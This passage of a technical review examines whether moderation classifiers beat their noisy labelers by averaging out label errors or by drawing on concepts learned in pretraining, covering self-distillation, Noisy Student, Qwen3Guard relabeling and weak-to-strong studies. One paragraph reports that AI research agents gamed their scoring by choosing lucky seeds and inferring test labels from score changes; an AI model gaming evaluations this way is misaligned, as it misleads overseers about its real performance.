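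Furlanello and colleagues got further gains by averaging the predictions of several generations of students. The averaging didn't need self-distillation, since *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) found on CIFAR-10 that such an ensemble does worse than an ensemble of networks trained independently from scratch. The gains could look like denoising because networks trained from different random starts make somewhat different mistakes.

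### Noisy Student

In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) trained a teacher on ImageNet, a large set of human-labeled photographs, and had it label a huge collection of other images. They then trained a student of equal or larger size on both sets, while distorting its input images and randomly switching off parts of its network. The "noise" in the method's name refers to these changes, though it is easily confused with noise in the labels. The teacher saw clean images and ran with its whole network, so they did nothing to make its labels worse.

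After three rounds, with each student becoming the next teacher, accuracy on ImageNet reached 88.4%, compared with 85.0% for the best earlier network of the same family. Xie and colleagues attribute 0.5 points of the gain to the larger network and 2.9 points to the method. With only one round and a student the same size as its teacher, the gain was about 0.8 points.

They also removed the noise step by step, using a mid-sized network as the teacher. The table gives ImageNet accuracy. They kept the noise on for the gold-labeled images throughout, so the comparison isolates its effect on the teacher-labeled images.

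| | 1.3 million teacher-labeled images | 130 million teacher-labeled images |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Student with all the noise | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| Student without distorted images | 83.6% | 84.6% |
| Student without any noise | 83.2% | 84.3% |

With the smaller collection, the student needed the noise to beat its teacher. Xie and colleagues explain that a student might otherwise just match its teacher, because an exact copy of the teacher already fits the soft labels perfectly. Distortion makes exact copying harder, because the student has to give the same answer for many altered versions of an image. Each label then also influences how the student classifies similar images, so a stray wrong label is more likely to conflict with correct labels on those images. The equivalent in moderation would be to train on several rewordings of each text, all with the label that the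 labeler gave the original.

This is better evidence for denoising than the born-again results, because a teacher that gets 16% of ImageNet wrong must have mislabeled many new images. The students again started from random weights, so they had no pretrained capabilities to elicit. But they also trained on the gold labels, which could correct the teacher's systematic errors as well as its random ones. Xie and colleagues also discarded images on which the teacher had low confidence, which probably removed many wrong labels before training began. Their experiment varied the noise applied to the student but didn't vary the errors in the labels. It therefore shows that a student does better when it is kept from copying the teacher, but not which of the teacher's errors it avoided.

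### Self-distillation when the labels are wrong

Theorists have since studied self-distillation with labels that someone has deliberately corrupted. Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, analyzed a simple classifier with two equally common classes, in which a share r of each class's labels has been flipped at random. They assumed that examples of the same class resemble each other to a fixed degree and that examples of different classes have nothing in common. The teacher trains on the flipped labels, and the student trains on the teacher's soft labels. There are three outcomes:

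- At low flip rates, the teacher already classifies everything correctly, and the student has nothing to add.
- In a middle range, the teacher reproduces every flipped label, so its accuracy is 1 − r, while the student gets everything right.
- Close to one half, both reproduce the flipped labels.

They proved that the student wins when the flip rate satisfies

max((1.08 − s)/2.08, (1 + s)/3.7) < r < 1 − 0.51(1 + s)²/(1 + 2s)

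where s = (1 − c)/(8nλ), c is the similarity of examples within a class, n is the number of examples per class and λ is the strength of the regularization. The proof covers values of s from 0.10 to 0.54. When s is 0.3, the student wins at flip rates from 37.5% to 46.1%, and the true range is somewhat wider because the proof uses conservative bounds.

A moderation student corresponds to the teacher in Das and Sanghavi's analysis, because it trains directly on the labeler's verdicts. The relevant result is therefore the one for low flip rates, where a single round of training corrects every random error. The result for the middle range of flip rates would apply to a team that trained a first student on the labeler's verdicts and a second on the first one's outputs. Das and Sanghavi also treat accuracy on the training examples as accuracy in general, since they assume unlimited data, whereas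 moderation teams score their students on texts outside the training set.

Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, showed more directly how the correction works. Under similar assumptions and a linear approximation, they derived a formula for a model's output on each training example. For two classes it becomes

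score = aᵗ × (own label) + (bᵗ − aᵗ) × (average label in its true class) + (1 − bᵗ) × ½

Here t is the number of training rounds, counting the teacher as round one. The constants a and b satisfy 0 < a < b < 1 and depend on the regularization and on how similar the examples are. The example's own label loses influence with each round, and the average label of its class gains influence at first.

Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, a = 0.3 and b = 0.9. After one round, an unsafe text with the correct label gets a score of 0.77 for "unsafe", and one wrongly labeled "safe" gets 0.47, just below the 0.5 cutoff. After a second round, the scores are 0.69 and 0.60. The mislabeled text is now classified correctly, but the model is less confident about the correctly labeled one. With many more rounds, both scores drift toward 0.5 and the model stops separating the classes.

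The same formula gives the condition for correcting every error. Jeong and Chung put the error rates into a corruption matrix C, in which C(k, k′) is the share of examples from class k that carry the label k′. After t rounds the model classifies everything correctly if, for every class k and every wrong label k′,

C(k, k) > C(k, k′) + 1 / ((b/a)ᵗ − 1)

The correct label must be more common in its class than any other label by some margin, and the required margin shrinks with each round. In the two-class example, where b/a = 3, the student can tolerate flip rates up to 25% after one round, about 44% after two and 48% after three. On CIFAR-100 with 80% of the labels corrupted, accuracy rose from 42.7% after one round to 45.3% after four. Jeong and Chung reached 47.5% by giving a student only the teacher's two most likely classes for each image, weighted equally. This doesn't work for safe/unsafe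 labels, because with only two classes every example would get the same label.

The corruption matrix records how often the labeler is wrong about each class, but not on which topics. A labeler that wrongly flags 10% of harmless texts has the same matrix whether those errors are scattered or all concern computer processes. The theory treats all examples of a class as equally similar, so it predicts that the correctly labeled harmless texts will outweigh the errors in both cases. But a real student can tell questions about processes from recipes, and will learn to flag the questions about processes. The guarantee therefore covers random errors but not systematic ones.

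Das and Sanghavi's experiments agree with the theory on the main point. They trained simple classifiers on the features of an image network pretrained on ImageNet, and compared student and teacher at several levels of random label corruption. With clean labels, the students were slightly worse than their teachers on all three datasets. On Caltech-256, which has photographs in 257 classes, the student beat its teacher by 2.5 points with 10% of the labels corrupted, 6.1 with 30% and 8.5 with 50%. The students also gained when each wrong label came from the five classes that were hardest for the teacher to tell apart from the right one. The correct label was still the most common one in its class, so averaging could work even though the errors had a pattern. Since the features came from pretraining, these students did not have to learn from the labels which images were similar.

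Heavy averaging can also introduce bias. In a simpler regression model, Das and Sanghavi showed that the more closely a student imitates its teacher, the less random errors affect it (lower variance), but the further its predictions shrink away from the truth on average (higher bias). As the labels get noisier, the student does best by imitating the teacher more. At very high noise, it can do best by going beyond imitation and training partly against the original labels.

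*Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) reports that when flip rates are near one half, a student that sees only the teacher's predictions does no better than the labels, because too many of each example's neighbors have wrong labels. For any flip rate below one half, however, extrapolating by some amount past the student's own soft predictions restores perfect accuracy, at least under the paper's assumptions.

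### Soft labels and label smoothing

Many of these results rely on soft labels, but denoising may also work without them. In *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025) examined whether self-distillation helps by denoising or by passing on "dark knowledge", the information that soft labels carry beyond the top answer. They analyzed a linear classifier on two overlapping clusters of points, with the best possible settings for each method. When no labels were wrong, self-distillation improved accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points. When some labels were wrong, it helped considerably more, and hard labels, which contain only the top answer, did about as well as soft ones. The gains were largest for medium-sized datasets. The analysis used a method from statistical physics that is not yet fully rigorous, but simulations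 matched the formulas. The result is encouraging for denoising in moderation, where the labeler often returns only a verdict.

A competing explanation is that self-distillation works by keeping the student from becoming overconfident. Label smoothing, an older method, does this by training a model toward, say, 85% for the labeled class instead of 100% and spreading the rest evenly over the other classes. *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2020) argues that a teacher's soft labels do the same thing but adjust the amount of smoothing for each example, so that a typical picture of a trout gets a more confident label than a blurry one.

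If the teacher did only that, a source of varied smoothing that takes less compute could replace it. Zhang and Sabuncu tried this on three image datasets. They set the average confidence in the correct class to about 85% for every method, so the methods differed only in how they distributed the smoothing. Self-distillation beat ordinary label smoothing in every comparison. A version without a separate teacher, which smoothed the labels more for images that were harder for the model itself, beat ordinary smoothing in all but one comparison and came close to self-distillation on one dataset.

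This account probably explains much of the gain when the labels are clean, as with born-again networks. It fits Das and Sanghavi's results less well, because they found no gain with clean labels and a larger gain as corruption increased, although smoothing may also help a model resist wrong labels. Averaging out label errors and smoothing are also hard to separate in principle. If a labeler flips 15% of its verdicts at random in both directions, the average label for a clearly unsafe text is 85% "unsafe", which is also what label smoothing would produce.

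The smoothing account matters little for a moderation student trained on hard verdicts, because the labeler supplies no confidence values. If a student is trained on the labeler's probabilities, its developers should also train a second student on the hard verdicts, using ordinary label smoothing of the same average strength. If the second student does equally well, the labeler's probabilities added nothing beyond smoothing.

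### Qwen3Guard's relabeled training data

Qwen3Guard is a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team (Qwen, 2025). Its developers are among the few in moderation who explicitly credit a gain to removing label errors. The training set has about 1.19 million prompts and replies. Several Qwen models voted on labels for the unlabeled data, and the resulting labels reached an F1 above 0.9 on a human-labeled validation set. Voting removes some of the individual models' random errors, but models from one family probably make many of the same mistakes, which voting doesn't remove.

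Qwen still considered the labels noisy and refined them in two steps. In the first, it split the data in half and trained a strict and a lenient model on each half. Each pair labeled the other half, and texts on which the pair disagreed got a third label, "controversial". Qwen3Guard treats controversial texts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. In the second step, which Qwen calls label distillation, it split the data again and used models trained on each half to correct the labels of the other. The teacher for this step was Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters.

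Splitting the data in half is a sensible way to remove random errors. A model trained on one half can't have memorized the labeling mistakes in the other. When it relabels a text from the other half, it assigns the label that similar texts received in the half it was trained on. This corrects most random errors but repeats the labelers' systematic ones, which are present in both halves.

Qwen tested the second step by training the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard with and without it. The table gives the average change in F1 across seven prompt benchmarks and seven reply benchmarks.

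| | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | +0.47 | +1.10 |
| Replies | +0.50 | +0.76 |

Qwen attributes the improvement to "distillation filtering out noisy annotations", but the gains are small and uneven. In strict mode, the average F1 on prompts rose by 0.47 points. All of that gain came from one benchmark, ToxicChat, which rose by 3.3 points, while the changes on the other six add up to zero. The comparison also gives the relabeled model an F1 of 88.4 on WildGuardTest prompts in strict mode, but the paper's main results give the same model 85.6 and use that figure in its average. If 85.6 is correct, the average gain falls to 0.07 points.

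Even a solid gain would not show that relabeling removed random errors, because the comparison measures benchmark scores, not how many labels were wrong before and after. The relabeling model was eight times the size of the student, so the gain may have come from a better labeler that corrected labels using knowledge from its own pretraining. The new labels might also have moved the boundaries of the "controversial" category. In loose mode, the F1 on HarmBench prompts, which are all harmful, rose from 96.8 to 99.2, so the student must have classified more of them as unsafe outright. Relabeling could have caused this by correcting mistakes or by moving borderline texts from "controversial" to "unsafe".

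The comparison is also between two students, one trained on the original labels and one on the refined labels. Qwen compares Qwen3Guard with other guard models but not with the Qwen models that labeled its data, so the results don't show whether the student beat its labelers.

In a better test, the Qwen team could have people label a few hundred of the examples whose labels changed, without seeing the old or new label. The team could then check whether the new labels are right more often than the old ones, and whether the corrected errors were scattered or concentrated on certain topics. It could also repeat the relabeling with a 4-billion-parameter model in place of Qwen3-32B. If the gain persisted, a larger model's knowledge could not be the cause, though the smaller model's own pretraining could still contribute.

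## How weak labels can bring out a concept of harm learned in pretraining

Unlike denoising, elicitation requires the student to have a usable concept of harm before it is trained on any labels. The idea comes from Burns and colleagues, who were studying how people could supervise AI models more capable than themselves. They studied this by having small models label training data for much larger ones.

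They argue that a model that can write complicated software has probably already learned a good deal about whether code does what the user asked for. A weak labeler can't teach the model this, but its labels only have to indicate which of the many concepts the model can recognize is the one wanted. A labeler that is wrong a quarter of the time may be good enough for this, as long as its labels fit the right concept better than they fit the alternatives.

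The risk is that the student just imitates its labeler. With unlimited training data, it should do so perfectly and therefore perform no better than the labeler. Burns and colleagues ran their experiments partly to find out how much real students imitate their labelers.

### Language tasks, chess and chatbot replies

They made each labeler by fine-tuning a small pretrained model on gold labels. The labeler then labeled new examples, and they fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. All the models started as base models from the GPT-4 family, which had only been pretrained. The largest had used about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest.

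| Task | What the models judged | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Yes-or-no questions about ethics, common sense, sentiment and other topics | Above 0.2 even with very weak labelers, often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best first move | Near 0 with the smallest labelers, above 0.4 for some pairs close in size |
| Reward modeling | Which of two chatbot replies people prefer | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |

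Students beat their labelers in nearly every pairing. But the gains were smallest in reward modeling, which is probably the closest of these tasks to moderation, since both involve predicting how people judge a chatbot's replies. The results on the language datasets may overstate how well the method works. Burns and colleagues point out that pretraining text probably contained similar questions and their answers, which would make the knowledge unusually easy to bring out.

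Two further experiments fit elicitation well. In the first, the researchers trained the reward-modeling students on the chatbot replies as plain text, without showing them which replies people preferred, before the usual training on weak labels. This raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2, even though the gold-trained student got the same extra step. The preference labels were no better than before, so the improvement came from a change in the student. But some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the text itself may have contained hints about quality.

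The other experiment changed the training target. Normally the student trains toward the labeler's answer. Burns and colleagues replaced this with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × labeler's answer + α × student's own answer, rounded to yes or no

They raised α gradually over the first fifth of training, up to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the labeler gives a question about killing a frozen process a 90% chance of being unsafe, and the student's own answer is "safe", which counts as 0. At α = 0.75 the target is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, so training pushes the student toward "safe". With the smallest labeler and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

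This large effect is what we would expect if the student's own judgment was better than its labels. It isn't conclusive, though, because the student has already trained on many weak labels by the time α is high, so its "own" answer may reflect an average of them. Burns and colleagues note that the method resembles older ones for handling random label errors.

Students agreed with their labelers more often than the labelers were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though a larger network has more capacity to memorize them. Elicitation explains this easily, since a larger model learns more in pretraining.

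Burns and colleagues contrast their work with born-again networks and Noisy Student, whose students started from random weights and had access to gold labels. In their own experiments, the students were pretrained and saw no gold labels, so pretrained knowledge could have corrected the labelers' mistakes but gold labels could not. The labelers were also much weaker relative to their students than in the earlier work.

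Burns and colleagues also tried two standard remedies for noisy labels. One was a loss function designed to tolerate wrong labels. The other, similar to Noisy Student's use of distorted images, rewarded the student for giving the same answer when a text was reworded. Neither improved on plain fine-tuning. This suggests that random errors were not the main obstacle, although the researchers describe these trials as preliminary and without much tuning. In a separate test with artificial labels, their students recovered well from purely random errors, so denoising does work on errors of that kind.

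### What fine-tuning does to the student's representations

If pretraining has already given the student the right concept, there should be traces of it inside the network. Burns and colleagues looked for them with linear probes, which are simple linear classifiers fitted to a model's frozen internal activations. They compared these accuracies, averaged over some of the language tasks:

| Method | Accuracy |
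|---|---|
| Linear probe on the pretrained student, fitted to gold labels | 72% |
| Student fine-tuned on weak labels, then a linear probe fitted to gold labels | 78% |
| Student fine-tuned on gold labels | 82% |

The 72% shows that the pretrained student's final layer already held a fair amount of the relevant information in a form that a linear classifier could read. Burns and colleagues probed only the final activations, so the rest of the information could have been in earlier layers or in a form that a linear classifier can't use.

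Fine-tuning on weak labels then closed 60% of the distance to the gold-trained student. The probe also did noticeably better than the same student's own answers, so the student had information that its answers didn't use. Weak labels made the concept easier to read, but reading it still took a probe trained on gold labels, so a team with only a labeler could not reach the probe's 78%.

It is also unclear whether fine-tuning uncovered a concept from pretraining or built one from the labels. Most of the weak labels were correct, so the network could have learned the concept from them. Repeating the experiment on a network of the same design with random initial weights would be a useful control. If weak labels made the concept just as readable in that network, pretraining would explain little of the result.

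### AlexNet as a labeler

Since the language tasks might have leaked into pretraining, Burns and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on images. The labeler was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were networks pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. They froze these networks, trained only a linear layer on top using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 ImageNet photographs, and tested on another 10,000.

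| Student's frozen network | AlexNet | Student | Gold-trained student | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

This experiment rules out two explanations that the language results leave open. The students could not have seen the answers in pretraining, because the pretraining data contained none. They also could not have learned new features from AlexNet's labels, because the networks were frozen. Both students learned from the same labels, yet ViT-B/8 ended up 3.5 points ahead of ResNet-50, most likely because its pretrained features were better.

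The DINO student's gain doesn't rule out denoising. With about 40 photographs per class, the linear layer has to learn what most images labeled "trout" have in common, and AlexNet's stray mistakes will tend to cancel. Good features also help with this, because they place images of trout close together. One could test how much averaging does without DINO's features by training a new linear layer on AlexNet's own features, using the same labels. If that student also gained several points, its gain could not be due to DINO.

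### Choosing among concepts the student already has

Theorists have tried to state exactly when weak labels can bring out what a student model has already learned. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) treat a pretrained model as a mixture of concepts. They use the example of a chatbot that should learn to talk like a pirate. The weak model, Falcon 7B, answers in pirate style but gets facts wrong, such as giving John Wayne as the actor who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. The strong model, GPT-3.5, has learned that Paul Newman played the role, and it can answer in many styles, including a pirate's. The weak answers should indicate which style to use without making the strong model's answers less accurate.

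In the mathematical version, the student answers a question x using concept k with probability αₖ. The answer under concept k is βₖ·x plus random noise of variance σ². One concept, k*, is correct, and the labeler uses a distorted version of it.

They first analyze ordinary fine-tuning on the labeler's answers, with a pull of strength η toward the original student. If L is the labeler's squared bias and S is the untrained student's, the expected error of the trained student is at least

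(1 / (1 + η))² × L + (η / (1 + η))² × S

The student learns all of the labeler's bias with no pull (η = 0) and stays as it was before training with a very strong one. A setting in between may come closer to the truth than either extreme, but it can't be fully correct because it is a compromise between two wrong answers.

Their alternative is to leave the student untrained at first and show it n of the labeler's answers as examples in its prompt. The student then answers further questions itself, and training uses those new answers instead of the labeler's. In the theory, the examples change how much weight the student gives each concept:

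new weight of concept k ∝ αₖ × exp(−Σⱼ (labeler's answer to xⱼ − βₖ·xⱼ)²)

A concept that fits the labeler's answers badly loses weight exponentially fast. The right concept doesn't have to fit them perfectly, only better than the others do. After training on m of the new answers, where x has d dimensions, the error is at most on the order of

dσ²/m + Σ over wrong concepts of (αₖ / αₖ*) × e^(−nρ)

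For a biased labeler, ρ = c²/(36σ²), where c measures how closely the labeler's version of the concept matches the true one. The labeler's bias therefore affects only how many examples the student needs. If c halves, the student needs four times as many, but the error still goes to zero.

A moderation example shows how elicitation differs from denoising. Suppose a student model has two candidate concepts, "asks for help hurting someone" and "contains violent words", and treats each label as 90% likely to match the right one. In 20 examples where the concepts disagree, 14 labels match the first concept and 6 match the second. If the concepts started out equally likely, the odds in favor of the first are now 9¹⁴⁻⁶, or about 43 million to one. The student will then use the first concept to label all texts on which the two disagree, including the kinds of text that the labeler consistently gets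 wrong. But if the labeler follows keywords on 14 of the 20, the odds favor the wrong concept by the same amount.

Somerstep and colleagues exclude that second case by assuming that the student already learned the right concept in pretraining and that the labeler's errors never favor another concept. Under these assumptions, their theory shows that weak labels can select the right concept.

Moderation students usually train directly on the labeler's verdicts, and Somerstep and colleagues prove a limit on that method. Their experiments are consistent with the proof. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on weaker models' solutions to math problems, it often did worse than before training, while relabeling the problems with examples in the prompt improved it. The limit may be less severe for moderation, because these tasks involve writing answers and the theory uses continuous outputs, whereas a safe/unsafe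 classifier can tolerate some bias without changing its verdict.

They also criticize how Burns and colleagues define success. In their view, the student should beat both its labeler and the same model before training on the weak labels. If a student could already outscore its labeler with a simple prompt, the weak labels did not improve it and may have made it worse.

### Finding a direction in a known subspace

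*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) assumes that the student knows less at the start. A neural network can represent a feature such as "harmful" as a direction in the space of its activations. In this theory, the student doesn't know the direction, but pretraining has narrowed it down to a small subspace, and the labeler's labels help the student find it there.

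The learning process goes like this:

1. The student's neurons for the task start out pointing in random directions within the subspace. If it has s dimensions, a typical neuron has an alignment of about 1/√s with the right direction, where 1 would be perfect.
2. The student generates inputs that lie almost entirely in the subspace, and the labeler scores them.
3. Each score nudges the neurons. Those that start with a slight lean the right way get pushed further that way, at a rate proportional to their current alignment.
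4. After a number of steps that grows roughly as s^(3/2), many of the neurons point close to the right direction.

The number of steps hardly depends on d, the dimension of the full space, even when d is far larger than s. In a simulation with d = 1,024 and s = 128, neurons that started with enough alignment reached about 0.95 within 10,000 steps, while ordinary fine-tuning on gold labels had not finished after 20 million. However, the gold-label run used inputs from all 1,024 dimensions, which probably caused most of its disadvantage, so the comparison provides little evidence about weak labels themselves.

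The theory's more important limit for explaining a classifier's winning score is that the student's error in finding the direction can't fall below the labeler's. Awano and Suzuki say the student surpasses its labeler because it learns the labeler's task about as well and also keeps its knowledge of other tasks, which the specialized labeler never had. So the theory alone doesn't explain a moderation student that beats its labeler at the labeler's own task. Such a student could be combining the learned direction with harder features it already had from pretraining, as in Moniri and Hassani's model.

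Like Somerstep and colleagues, Awano and Suzuki assume that the student already has the relevant knowledge. In their model, pretraining has found the right subspace and sorted the student's neurons into groups by task, and the labeler's neurons point in almost exactly the right directions. These are reasonable idealizations, but a proof that assumes such a subspace can't show whether a particular half-billion-parameter student has one for harm.

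### Gains that appear during pretraining

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took hundreds of versions of the open language model families Pythia and OLMo, saved at different points during pretraining, and trained them on weak labels. Only versions from later in pretraining beat their labelers, and the change was fairly abrupt. The gains also correlated with how clearly a model represented concepts as linear directions.

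This is good evidence that the gains depend on pretraining, but it doesn't show how. Pretraining may give the student the concept of harm, or it may just make the student better at telling which texts are alike, which denoising also requires.

Yao and colleagues' theory doesn't settle the matter. They prove that a student with random weights can't learn a certain kind of difficult concept, but the proof applies even when all the labels are correct, so the student fails because the concept is too hard to learn from scratch, not because the labels are weak. In the theory, a pretrained student starts close enough to the truth to improve, until the labeler's systematic bias stops it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that in other theories weak-to-strong gains arise without pretraining, for instance through strong regularization.

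### Experiments on harm

Few researchers have tested weak-to-strong training on judgments of harm, and the experiments so far are small. In *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024) used GPT-2 small to label prompts as safe or unsafe and trained GPT-2 medium, about three times its size, on the labels. The labeler scored 0.725 and the student 0.750. GPT-2 medium trained on gold labels scored 0.863, so the student recovered 18% of the gap between the labeler and the gold-trained model (a PGR of 0.18).

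They then trained several labelers on different samples of the data and combined their votes. The voted labels scored 0.731, and a student trained on them scored 0.754. Voting removes mistakes that differ from one labeler to the next, yet the student kept nearly all of its lead, which slightly favors elicitation. But voting changed the results by less than a percentage point, and there are no confidence intervals, so the changes could easily be noise.

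The dataset is a bigger problem. The 6,421 unsafe prompts came mainly from two safety benchmarks, while ChatGPT wrote safe prompts to make up for a shortage. A student could do well by learning to recognize ChatGPT's style, without any concept of harm.

Ye and colleagues also report a result on the toxicity of text that models write, rather than on how well they classify it. Average toxicity was 0.259 for the weak model, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the gold-trained model. Their table gives a PGR of 0.373, but by these averages the student closed 0.037 of the 0.059 gap, which is a PGR of 0.63. The printed figure matches the share of the gap that remained.

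A year later, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had models choose the less harmful of two chatbot replies. They used 4,000 pairs of replies from the CAI-Harmless dataset for each of the initial training, the weak labels and the test. The models were four sizes of GPT-2 and four of Pythia, the Pythia models having 70 million to 1 billion parameters. Better labelers produced better students. But when the students were trained for longer, their accuracy fell back toward the labeler's. GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, ended up less accurate than its labeler, the smallest GPT-2 model, which scored 90.95%.

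A student's advantage over its labelers can disappear if training goes on too long. That fits elicitation, in which the labels first activate the pretrained concept and then gradually overwrite it. It fits denoising equally well, because a large model trained for many rounds will start to memorize individual wrong labels.

The labelers in this experiment were also very good. The smallest Pythia model reached 92.45% after training on gold labels, which left its students less than eight points to gain. When a model with 70 million parameters does that well, the harmful replies in the dataset probably differ from the harmless ones in fairly obvious ways. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about borderline cases, where a richer concept of harm would matter most.

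### What automated researchers recovered

AI agents developed the most successful weak-to-strong methods so far. In a project by Wen and colleagues, agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences, with a labeler of half a billion parameters and a student of 4 billion. Several of the agents' methods directly used the student's knowledge.

One of them, with a PGR of 0.93, began by searching the student's activations, without labels, for a direction along which it gave consistent answers when two replies swapped places. The direction separated the replies into two groups but didn't indicate which group was better, so the method chose whichever answer agreed with most of the weak labels. It then trained the student mainly on examples where the labeler and this direction agreed. This is close to pure elicitation, because the first step used the labels for little more than deciding which group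 was better.

Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, combined both mechanisms. It estimated how often the labeler was wrong on different kinds of example and used the student's predictions from before training as a starting guess for the correct labels. Where the labeler seemed unreliable, the corrected label followed the student's prediction.

Such methods stopped working when the student's own predictions added little useful information. The agents' best method also worked on math and coding problems. A second method, which relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, worked on math but failed on coding, where those predictions were much worse. When Wen and colleagues tried the error-estimating method on Claude Sonnet 4 with their production training system, the gain was half a point, within the noise. They attribute this to weak signals from the base model's own preferences,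 which they suspect they failed to elicit properly.

The high scores also need some discounting because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some used this to pick lucky random seeds or work out individual test labels from changes in the score. None of the tasks was about harm, and a chatbot's preference for helpful answers may be easier to bring out than a concept of harm that has to match a particular policy.

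### When the labeler is the larger model

In almost all of these experiments, the student was larger than its labeler. Moderation classifiers are usually smaller than their labelers, so it seems odd to suggest that they had already learned more about harm in pretraining.

Developers add to the difficulty by picking the best labeler they can find. Cruz Filho and colleagues tested several guard models on their gold benchmark and chose Llama Guard 3 8B, which had the best macro-F1 and the fewest false alarms. The 1-billion-parameter version largely failed to produce labels for self-harm and sensitive information. If a smaller model from the same family struggles with whole categories of harm, an even smaller student is unlikely to have a better concept of them that weak labels could bring out.

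A defender of elicitation can reply that the student's latent concept of harm only has to be better than the labeler's verdicts, not the labeler's own concept of harm, and only on some kinds of text. The student learns from those verdicts, which may not reflect everything the labeler has learned. The prompt may describe the policy badly, or the labeler's safety training may make it flag anything that mentions violence. GPT-4 can certainly explain what killing a frozen process means, but a prompt with a long list of hazards could still lead it to mark the question as unsafe.

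The evidence that prompting underuses a model's knowledge of harm is mixed. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that small classifiers trained on the frozen activations of Llama-3.1-8B reached F1 scores of 83% to 99% on three harm benchmarks. This shows that the activations contain much information about harm. But the classifiers had 12.6 million parameters, while a linear probe on the same activations would need only a few thousand, so they may have learned much of the task themselves. They were also trained on benchmark data, so they could have learned each benchmark's conventions.

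*False Sense of Security* (2025), by contrast, suggests that prompting brings out more than probing does. Its probes did poorly on kinds of text they hadn't been trained on, while the same sort of models answered with high accuracy when asked whether a text was safe. *Prefix Probing* (2025) goes further and assumes that a model's prompted score is the upper bound on what it can do. It makes this assumption so that methods can be compared, and a model that scored higher after fine-tuning would contradict it.

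A model's size is a poor guide to how well it judges content. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe a content-labeling model with 9 billion parameters that matched or beat models about a hundred times its size across seven areas of harm. They trained it to read and apply written policies, whereas the larger models were general-purpose. So a smaller model can do better than a large labeler, but this result doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from knowledge the smaller model had before that training.

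Even if the labeler knows more than its verdicts show, the student needs a good concept of harm to avoid learning the errors in those verdicts. Small models may have only a crude one. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. A student with such a crude concept would make the same mistake about frozen processes as the labeler.

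A small student can also beat a large labeler without knowing anything that the labeler doesn't. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) analyze students that can represent only some patterns. Such a student copies the labeler's errors where they follow a pattern it can represent and drops the rest. In the simplest case,

gain = (labeler error that the student can't represent) − (part of the truth that the student can't represent)

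where both are mean squared errors. They give an example of two situations in which the labelers have the same average error, 5. The student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending only on whether the labelers' largest errors fall outside what the student can represent.

By this reasoning, a student's small size can be an advantage. Llama Guard might misjudge certain prompts because of a subtle interaction between their wording and its list of hazards. A student with 66 million parameters may be unable to learn that interaction, in which case the errors will average out as if they were random. The student would then correct errors by denoising even though they are systematic in the ordinary sense.

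## Where the two explanations predict the same result

Denoising can still occur when a labeler always gives the same verdict on the same text, because errors that follow a strict rule can still average out. For example, a labeler might give the wrong verdict whenever the number of letters in a text is divisible by ten. Anyone who knew the rule could predict every mistake, but a student model reads text in chunks of several letters and would have great trouble learning it. About a tenth of the stalking requests and a tenth of the recipes would be mislabeled, with nothing the student could easily use to distinguish them from the rest, so it would average out the errors as if they were random.

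An error acts as noise if the student can't predict it from the text, even if someone else could. In Li and Cai's analysis, a student's small size kept it from learning its labeler's errors. Pretraining can have the same effect, because it determines which texts the student treats as similar.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give an example with movie reviews. Their labeler is a crude rule that calls a review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", calls it negative if the reverse is true, and leaves the rest unlabeled. The rule makes many mistakes, since an admiring review may describe a horrible villain, but it makes them consistently.

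A student that sees only which words occur in a review can copy this rule exactly, including its mistakes, by giving those two words large weights and ignoring all others. Lang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a pretrained model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. This student did not reproduce the rule exactly, and it corrected some of the mistakes. Whether the errors in a set of labels are systematic or partly random can therefore depend on which student is trained on them.

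### A bound based on similar texts

Lang and colleagues turned this idea into a bound on the student's error. The bound relies on the fact that if a student treats similar texts alike, copying a wrong label means also mislabeling similar texts whose labels are correct.

In this example, a labeler sees six unsafe requests for help with secretly reading a partner's messages. The labeler correctly marks A, B, C and D unsafe, but marks X and Y safe. Two requests are neighbors, joined by a line, if they are close paraphrases. The table shows two possible sets of lines.

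| Mislabeled request | Correctly labeled neighbors, graph 1 | Correctly labeled neighbors, graph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| Y | C, D | none |

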